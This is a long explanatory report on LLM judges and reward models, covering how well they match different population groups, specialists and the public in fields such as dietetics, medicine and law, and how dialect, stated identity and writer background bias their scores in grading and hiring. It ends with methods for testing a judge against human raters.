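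But the method did not reliably beat the much simpler method of predicting each rater's most frequent choice every time. It also did poorly when raters disagreed with the consensus, which is where individual prediction matters most. Raters disagreed on a little over a fifth of the pairs, and the judges predicted the rater's actual choice in about 36% of these cases. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, while predicting the consensus would always be wrong. People who often chose "neutral" were especially hard to predict on helpfulness.

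### What carries over from polls to judging

A judge has less information about a group's views than a synthetic respondent does. Many polls have published results by group on subjects like abortion and climate change, but nobody has published how women or Black readers rate a newly posted comment. Background also explains much less of how people rate texts than of how they vote, as an earlier section described.

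The differences between groups are therefore usually small, and a group prompt can easily add more error than it removes. In 13 of the 15 cases above, the group's average was within 0.03 of the overall average, or about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. A judge that matched the overall average and ignored the group would be very close to the group's average. It would still miss the comments on which groups disagree sharply, but so would a prompt that pushes most ratings in the same direction.

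Asking a judge to estimate a group's answers, such as the percentage of women who would find a comment offensive, looks safer than asking it to play a member of the group. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment with 996 American participants. Simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for the aggregate directly. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in results that count against synthetic ones, but this gives it little reason to favor one way of using a model over the other.

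Small changes to the question can affect the judge's answers, whichever question the developer chooses. Shor, Kennedy and Austin's *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of Americans' policy opinions and found that the models were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt and gave weak results for subgroups. A group prompt that passes a test on one model may fail after the developer edits the prompt or upgrades the model.

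The errors can also defeat the purpose of the prompt. Suppose a platform wants to protect Black women and tells its judge to rate comments as a Black woman would. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, this prompt raised instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.104, but Black women's ratings were only 0.061 above the overall average. If the judge was already too strict, the platform would remove comments that most Black women did not find offensive, possibly including some that Black women wrote.

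## Do judges side with the public or with specialists?

People don't need special training to say whether an email is rude, but judge models also grade answers about diet, mental health, law and scientific research. Specialists and the public often prefer different answers on these subjects, so a judge can't always agree with both.

A judge that sides with the public may lack the specialists' knowledge, or it may have that knowledge and still apply the public's standard of a good answer. Developers need to know which, because a better instruction can correct a wrong standard but not missing knowledge.

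Agreement rates alone don't show whether a judge sides with the public or with specialists. Suppose specialists always prefer the more accurate of two answers, the public always prefers the more detailed one, and the more accurate answer is also the more detailed in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the more detailed answer will agree with the specialists on those 70 pairs, whether it does so because it can't recognise errors or because it recognises every error but gives more weight to detail.

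An experiment can test whether a judge lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't put accuracy first. Telling the judge to put accuracy first adds no facts, so if its verdicts improve, it already had the knowledge. If they don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the judge may have the facts but be wrong about what specialists value. Researchers can also give the judge the correct facts, which helps only if it lacked them, or ask it directly which answer is more accurate and compare its reply with its overall verdict.

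### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an AI judge with both specialists and lay people. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each prompt in their own field. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, also chose between the answers. All three models are now obsolete.

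The researchers also tried an expert persona, telling the judge to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. This works like a group prompt but names a profession.

| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Default judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
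| Default judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

The default judge agreed with lay people more than with specialists, and it agreed with specialists less than the specialists agreed with one another. With the persona, it agreed slightly more with specialists and slightly less with lay people.

The sample is very small. One prompt out of 25 is worth four percentage points, which is the persona's whole effect in each field. One changed verdict, on a prompt where specialists and lay people disagree, could produce both the gain and the loss. The gap between lay people and specialists is four prompts in dietetics and five in mental health.

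Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap is highly significant (p < 0.0001). A test that treated each prompt as one observation would give a p-value of only about 0.2 for dietetics and 0.1 for mental health, so theirs must have treated each person's choice as a separate observation. But ten people who answer the same 25 prompts don't provide 250 independent tests of a judge. It would also help to know how often the lay people agreed with one another, since any sensible judge will match a group more often when its members agree.

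### What the reasons show

The participants and the judge also explained their choices. Specialists often rejected an answer because it contained a mistake or could do harm. One dietitian objected that an answer didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers.

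The judge and the specialists also had different standards for clarity. The judge tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while specialists wanted short, simple answers that a client could follow. One psychologist said that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disagreement over detail reflects different standards, whereas a missed error could come from either cause.

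Szymanski and colleagues also asked which answer was better in particular respects, such as accuracy. In mental health, the default judge agreed with the psychologists on accuracy 80% of the time but on the better answer overall only 60% of the time. This gap would be expected if the judge had the knowledge but applied a different standard. In dietetics, it agreed with the dietitians on accuracy only 56% of the time, which suggests that it lacked knowledge. The researchers suggest that fads and conflicting advice about food in the training text make dietetics harder to learn.

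The persona raised agreement on accuracy in dietetics from 56% to 67%, so the default verdicts may not have reflected quite all of the model's relevant knowledge. But in mental health, it cut agreement on clarity from 70% to 40%. Szymanski and colleagues think the persona led the model to favour technical language as typical of an expert, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail would confuse clients. The persona seems to have produced a stereotype of how an expert judges, much as group prompts produced stereotypes of how women or Black raters judge.

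Each prompt had two of these narrower questions, spread over five categories, so each category had only about ten. The change in accuracy therefore comes from roughly one question, and the change in clarity from roughly three.

The researchers' main explanation for the judge's closeness to lay people is that most post-training raters are lay people themselves. They didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same prompts.

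### Newer judges and physicians

Later studies of medical judges are larger and use better models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), agreement with physicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as checking documentation, and from 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

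The high agreement on structured tasks fits both explanations. These tasks use a detailed rubric, which replaces the judge's own standard with the specialists', and they also require less medical knowledge.

High agreement rates can be misleading too. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an evaluation in which five open models checked answers to 270 medical questions for eight kinds of safety problem. The models matched human labels between 68% and 99% of the time. If only 5% of answers have a certain problem, a judge that never reports it will be right 95% of the time.

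Judges have agreed less with specialists in direct comparisons on difficult questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had leading models and clinical specialists compare the same pairs of answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. Two of the better-aligned judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with the specialists of 0.467 and 0.267. The judges also reported larger differences between the tools than the specialists did.

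Combining several models into a jury gave a correlation of −0.067. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, so this result suggests that the judges had similar preferences that the specialists didn't share. In another comparison, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and juries helped little. The paper recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, because a judge may agree with physicians about whether an answer is complete but not about whether a treatment is safe.

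Specialists also differ in how strict they are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians rated the same 50 responses to questions that left out relevant information. One accepted 52% of the responses and the other 70%. All four judge models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Researchers who had consulted only the more lenient clinician might have concluded that the judges were about right.

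These results compare judges with clinicians, not with patients. Low agreement with clinicians doesn't show that a judge agrees with the public, since the judge could disagree with both.

### Judge Newsom and the meaning of "landscaping"

In law, the public's answer is sometimes the correct one. American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a word in a contract or statute, even if a specialist would define it differently. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful method.

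Kevin Newsom, the appeals court judge mentioned earlier, proposed consulting chatbots in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). The question in the case was whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that models train on "a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He concluded that they can make useful predictions about how ordinary people use words.

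*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes the rest of Newsom's reasoning. Dictionary editors have to choose which meanings to include, and court judges rarely explain why they picked one definition over another. Surveys measure public understanding directly, but courts lack the time and money to run them regularly. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, and they can take context into account. Newsom also recommended that court judges publish their questions and the models' answers, as he did.

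He asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It replied that the word refers to changing the visible features of a piece of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, such as by planting trees or installing paths, fences and water features. This resembles a dictionary entry more than the poll Roberts had in mind, since it doesn't show what share of people would call installing a trampoline "landscaping".

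Newsom raised several objections himself. Models don't learn from offline speech, so they may miss how people without internet access use a word. They can also miss regional meanings. In parts of the United States, a "toboggan" is a knitted hat, but ChatGPT defined it only as a sled. Merriam-Webster's dictionary includes the hat, so the model quite possibly learned that meaning but left it out because the sled is more common. Newsom also considered whether lawyers might search for a prompt that produces the answer they want. In a later case, about the phrase "physically restrained", he proposed a smaller role for models, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

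### "Prompting from the bench"

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (*Prompting from the bench*, 2025) call Newsom's reasoning the "omniscience" argument. They object that training a model on people's everyday language does not necessarily teach it to reason about how people use words. When a court judge asks for a definition, the model may draw mainly on what dictionaries, textbooks and online forums say about language, and much less on how people use the word in conversation.

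The test used 138 invented insurance disputes on which 1,338 American native English speakers had already given their opinions. In one, a car insurance policy covers accessories, and an accident damages the owner's satellite navigation system. Participants could answer that the policy covered the loss, that it didn't, or that they couldn't decide.

The researchers gave the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models. They worded each question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", asking whether the person was *not* covered, or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. A consistent model that gives "covered" a probability of 70% should give "not covered" 30%, whatever the wording.

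The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's. For the instruction-tuned models that showed a correlation, the correlation depended on the model's size and on how the researchers worded the question. Small changes in wording often led to very different conclusions, so a party to a lawsuit could choose the wording that favours its side.

These results count against the idea that models simply apply the public's standard. The prompts asked how ordinary speakers would understand the word, so a model that judged as the public does should have done well. But the models are old, and the prompts required one-word answers, which the researchers acknowledge is probably not how a court judge would use a model. An earlier study that Posner and Saran cite in *Judge AI* found that GPT's answers matched people's reasonably well on a famous problem about which objects a ban on vehicles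 in a park covers.

### The generative reasonable person

Many legal rules depend on what a "reasonable person" would do or understand. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether models answer such questions as lay people do or as legal textbooks prescribe. Arbel repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He had previously argued for using models to interpret contracts, so he came to the question as a supporter.

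He ran each decision in a separate session with no access to the others and assigned the versions of each scenario at random, as in an experiment with human participants. A model that saw two versions side by side might have inferred which difference he was testing. He also avoided asking the models directly what counts as reasonable, because they were trained on the textbooks and would repeat them.

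Textbooks often explain negligence with the Hand formula, which compares costs and benefits. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. If a $100 precaution would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500, so leaving it out is negligent. The human participants cared less about this comparison than about whether the person had behaved as others normally do. The models had the same priorities.

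The models also reproduced a surprising pattern in judgments about consent. People think a lie about an important detail undermines consent less than a lie about the basic nature of the transaction, even when the detail matters more to the person deceived. Both models and lay people rated hidden fees in contracts as more enforceable than fair. The models' judgments were closer to ordinary consumers' than to elite lawyers'.

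The models' judgments followed lay people's even where those conflict with legal doctrine. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the models were trained on a great deal of legal doctrine. But Arbel used the models as stand-ins for ordinary participants. A judge model prompted for a legal opinion might apply the doctrine.

Arbel's results and those of Purushothama and colleagues can be reconciled because they tested different things. Arbel compared different versions of a scenario, and a model that rates every version 20 points too high still gets the difference between them right. Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models were right about each dispute, whatever the wording. Arbel also found that models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. A court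 deciding whether a policy covers a particular trampoline needs an answer to that case, and the evidence that models can provide one is weaker.

### Law students and experienced judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o with professional judges and law students. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a fictional appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had adapted from a real war crimes case. The case concerned a military officer convicted of helping others commit crimes during the war in the former Yugoslavia. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

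Each participant received the lower court's decision, the agreed facts, arguments from both sides and one earlier ruling as a precedent. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the court and showed no remorse. His character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

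| Defendant | Precedent supports upholding | Precedent supports overturning |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Law favours upholding, sympathy favours overturning | Both favour overturning |
| Unsympathetic | Both favour upholding | Law favours overturning, dislike favours upholding |

The federal judges gave the precedent little weight on average and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. The law students were more likely to follow the precedent and less likely to let sympathy affect them. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, so it decided more like the students. Posner and Saran tested many other models and largely confirmed the result.

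GPT-4o understood the law and applied it more faithfully than the federal judges did, so missing knowledge doesn't explain this result either. Posner and Saran point out that most people wouldn't consider the students qualified to be judges, yet the students also followed the law more closely than the judges did. The model and the judges applied different standards, and which standard was better depends on whether a good judge should ever let the human side of a case outweigh the rules.

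This result differs from Arbel's finding that models judge as lay people do, perhaps because the tasks differed. Posner and Saran gave the model the relevant precedent and asked it to decide an appeal, while Arbel gave models everyday situations and no rule to apply. A model may use the legal standard when the task supplies one and ordinary social expectations when it doesn't. *Judge AI* also cites research in which models' grades for law exams correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93, and exams usually have a fairly definite marking standard. Neither the appeal study nor the exam study shows that models sided with the public, because neither compared them with people who had no legal training.

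### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are harder to judge, because often nobody can look up the correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A judge that could do so reliably might replace some of the feedback researchers now give one another.

The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

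Even these specialists often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences that the researcher reported holding with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

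The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the results are less certain than they would be with 92 independent pairs.

### Knowledge or standard in TASTE

Baig and colleagues also gave the models the rubric that the researchers had received, which described how to score a proposal. It raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%. The rubric mainly explains a standard and adds little knowledge of the field, so these two models had apparently been applying the wrong standard. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained only one or two points.

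The models also put too much weight on whether a proposal answered the research question in the prompt. They had read the rubric that told researchers not to focus on this, yet their explanations relied on it 42% of the time when both proposals responded to the same question, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs concerned. Since removing information can't have added to the models' knowledge, accuracy must have risen because they stopped rewarding proposals for doing what the user asked, the quality that makes a chatbot's reply good.

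Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, so it already had some of the knowledge it needed. It was the only model that benefited from more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a certain researcher liked.

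The researchers' own disagreements show that knowledge still matters. About 9% arose because one of them didn't know about earlier work, and another 23% because they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they applied different standards, giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A model could fall short of the specialists in any of these ways.

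The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The specialists' choices may therefore reflect first impressions more than careful judgment. None of the raters were lay people, so the test can't show whether the models would have matched the public better.

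Someone could carry out the proposals in TASTE and compare the results of those the models preferred with the results of those the researchers preferred. This check would depend less on anyone's preferences. If the models' choices did as well as the researchers' choices, the low agreement between them would suggest that they have different standards, whereas if the models' choices did much worse, the models would more likely be missing knowledge.

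## Do judges mark text down because of who seems to have written it?

A judge model can agree more with some groups' ratings than with others', as earlier sections described. It can also give lower scores to text that seems to come from certain writers. A judge may have either bias without the other.

Suppose two emails make the same request, one in mainstream English and one in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. If Black and White raters all give the mainstream email 4 out of 5 for politeness and the other email 3, a judge that gives the same scores matches both groups but takes off a point for dialect. Now suppose White raters give both emails 4 and Black raters give both 3. A judge that gives both emails 4 matches only the White raters, but it doesn't mark either email down for its dialect.

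A judge that represents the public perfectly will also reproduce any prejudice the public has against certain writers. To test whether a judge marks text down because of who seems to have written it, researchers keep the content fixed and change only the dialect, the writer's name or the writer's stated identity.

### The same message in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a program to rewrite the requests and replies in African American Language, following rules for its grammar and pronunciation. On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in the rewritten versions than in the originals. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models and never exceeded 7 points.

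For example, one model preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave the number. The model had become worse at telling a good reply from a bad one. It wasn't favouring one dialect over the other, because both replies were in the same dialect as the request.

Mire and colleagues also compared each reply's score with the score of its translation. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher than African American Language. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference.

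The models may have marked text down more for awkwardness than for dialect. Speakers of African American Language rated the program's respellings only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test on human-written tweets also has a weakness, because reward models normally score replies to a request and the tweets weren't replies to anything.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent result from 2,019 pairs of tweets that Mire and colleagues had also used. The researchers asked three chat models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulateness. All three rated the mainstream versions more favourably on nearly every trait, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulateness. Rating how articulate a tweet is probably invites more stereotyping of its writer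 than rating how good a reply is.

The gaps generally widened when the models saw both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Many judges compare two texts at once, so tests that show them one text at a time may underestimate the penalty. But dialect was the only real difference between these paired tweets, and it may matter less when two texts also differ in content.

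Judges also favour some languages over others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most models favoured the English answer when they compared answers in two languages. Judges tend to prefer text they find predictable, but this explained only part of the preference for English.

### Adding a line about identity

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which measures how easily 12 kinds of irrelevant change mislead a judge. They started with pairs of replies for which human raters had already chosen the better one. For the gender and race tests, they added a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better reply. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 pairs right and then switches to the worse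 reply in 16 of them, its rate is 20%.

The table gives simple averages of the published rates for 11 judges that write out a verdict and seven reward models.

| What the researchers changed | Judges that write a verdict | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39% | 25% |
| Attractive formatting | 34% | 36% |
| Order of the replies | 25% | Not applicable |
| Stated race | 24% | 32% |
| Citations and appeals to authority | 22% | 8% |
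| Stated gender | 18% | 26% |

Stated identity was less misleading than length for judges that write a verdict, but slightly more misleading than length for reward models. Individual models varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rates of 10% for gender, 13% for race and 11% for length, while one reward model based on Llama 3.1 reached 55% for race.

The comparison with length isn't quite fair, because the researchers changed more in the length test. They removed padding from the better reply and added it to the worse one, whereas in the identity tests they added one sentence to one reply.

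It is also unclear whether the judges objected to the identity or to the sentence stating it. "I am a woman" is a strange way for a chatbot to begin an answer about square roots, and a judge might reasonably mark the answer down for including something irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a neutral sentence for comparison or report separate results for women and men, or for Black and White identities.

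In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model the same answer twice with different opening sentences. An unbiased model should prefer each version half the time. They trained one model on answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice, using readers' upvotes as the preferences. It preferred the version beginning "I am a woman" to the one beginning "I am a man" in 90% of cases, and to the one with no added opening in 99%. It preferred "I am black" to "I am white" in 79%. When only the worse of two different answers began with "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

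By contrast, models trained on Anthropic's preference data preferred answers that didn't state a gender, and they tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black". Chatbots wrote the answers in that dataset, so a human identity probably looked out of place. This supports the suspicion that some of the effect in JudgeBiasBench comes from how odd the sentence is, though that can't explain a preference between "white" and "black".

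The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but mostly favoured the same identities after training on the same Reddit data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

### The opinions and stereotypes that reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined both whose opinions reward models match and how they score statements about different groups. Reward models don't answer survey questions, so Elle gave seven of them each question together with each possible answer and recorded the scores. A formula called softmax turned the scores into an answer distribution:

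share for answer i = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … )

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared the resulting distributions with those of 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA, the collection of American opinion polls described earlier.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. This may partly reflect the scale of each model's rewards. Doubling the rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 changes the shares to about 87%, 12% and 2% without changing the order of the answers.

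The models' rankings of which groups they matched best were more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views poorly. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, found a liberal, well-educated profile in OpenAI's later models. One possible explanation is that a reward model that scores every answer similarly produces a nearly even distribution, which is closest to groups whose members disagree most.

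To test for stereotypes, Elle used questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. The right answer is "unknown", because the question doesn't give enough information to tell. Two models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, and Beaver never scored "unknown" highest. In a second test, UltraRM gave higher scores to stereotyped sentences for every demographic group, while several small models were just as likely to give the higher score to a sentence that made no sense. The models therefore didn't share one set of stereotypes, but all seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

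Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer that stated the person's identity. Most models matched the group better without these additions. In the tests for stereotypes, the additions made Beaver and another model, LLM-Blender, more likely to reward stereotyped sentences, but made DeBERTa less likely to do so.

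Reward models probably respond poorly to such prompts because they are trained to score answers as past raters did, not to take on a role. The added text is also the same for every answer, so it can change how the model ranks them only if the model has learned which answers the group prefers. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

### Why a bias in a reward model spreads

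A bias does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary judge because training other models on the reward model's scores can pass on the bias and magnify it. Suppose a model is equally likely to reply in mainstream English or another dialect, and the reward model scores mainstream English 0.2 higher. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of mainstream English by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

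Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models they tested gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the request was in African American Language, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models similarly favoured mainstream continuations of text in the dialect. But the paper didn't trace this preference to reward models, and pretraining could also have caused it.

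Some users may want replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that didn't. Lower accuracy on requests in the dialect is easier to call a fault, because its speakers get worse service.

### Grading essays

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They then had two models grade every version from 1 to 10 and told them to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

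| Points lost on essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The instructions weren't enough to prevent the penalty. In mathematics and programming, where a grader can check the answer, most differences were close to zero. The study used only 20 essay questions, and rewriting an essay in slang may make its argument less clear.

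*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 real essays from an English test. A model trained on human scores gave speakers of European languages higher marks than speakers of East Asian languages, even among essays that human graders had put in the same band (low, medium or high). But essays in the same band can differ in quality. The middle band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and German speakers' essays in it were probably better on average than Japanese speakers', since 61% of all German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. At least part of the gap could therefore reflect better writing.

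An AI judge can grade the same essay differently when the prompt describes its author differently. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), Warr found that ChatGPT 3.5 tended to score the same writing lower when the prompt described the student as poor or at a struggling school. In a single demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a GPT model scored a third-grade essay higher when the prompt called the student White instead of Black. Graders rarely need this information, so schools can leave it out of the prompt, but they can't remove a student's writing style.

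### Screening job applications

Several studies of hiring have found that models favour women and Black applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The models decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

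GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training overcorrected the original bias. But they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

GPT-3.5's racial gap was almost the same as that of human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. By this measure, GPT-3.5 represented human employers best, and it was also the model that discriminated against Black applicants.

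*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name, because a score gap between two groups doesn't show whether a judge marked one down or the other up. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the judge has to decide. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each applicant's salary. On average, all five gave the male versions estimates 1% to 3% higher. The versions also differed in stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary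 recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found that another DeepSeek model gave men higher salary estimates. An employer that checks a judge only for bias in choosing interviewees could therefore miss bias in the pay it recommends.

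## How to test a judge against a population and correct it

A judge model that agrees with people 60% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often people agree with each other. If two people give the same answer only 60% of the time, the judge does as well as another person. The most useful tests therefore compare a judge with a human rater on the same task.

### Replacing one rater

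*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes leaving out one human rater at a time and checking whether that person or the judge agrees more with the others. Suppose five people have rated 100 comments and the developer leaves one of them out. If three of the other four call a comment offensive, a judge that says "offensive" matches 75% of them and a left-out rater who said "not offensive" matches 25%, so the judge agrees more with the others on that comment.

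Ties count for both sides. If the judge wins on 25 comments, the rater wins on 20 and they tie on 55, the judge does at least as well as the rater on 80% of the comments, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 75%. The developer then subtracts a margin from the rater's figure because the judge is so much cheaper. The margin is usually 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. With a 10-point margin, the judge leads 80% to 65%. That lead is a little over twice its standard error, so the judge beats this rater.

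The developer repeats the comparison for every rater and uses a stricter significance threshold, because each additional test makes a win by chance more likely. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 texts.

A judge can pass this test without reflecting the range of people's views, because one that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than one whose answers vary the way people's do.

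The method also requires the same people to rate every text, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test*, from November 2026, removes this requirement by comparing small panels. The developer draws a random sample of texts with three human ratings for each, and measures how well the ratings agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The developer then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and measures agreement again. This is repeated a few hundred times with new samples, and the judge passes if agreement stays above an allowed minimum in about 95% of the repetitions.

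The minimum depends on how much people disagree. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by 10%. If human agreement is 0.20, disagreement is 0.80, so agreement may fall by 0.08, to 0.12. If human agreement is 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01. When people hardly agree, random answers can pass, so the researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

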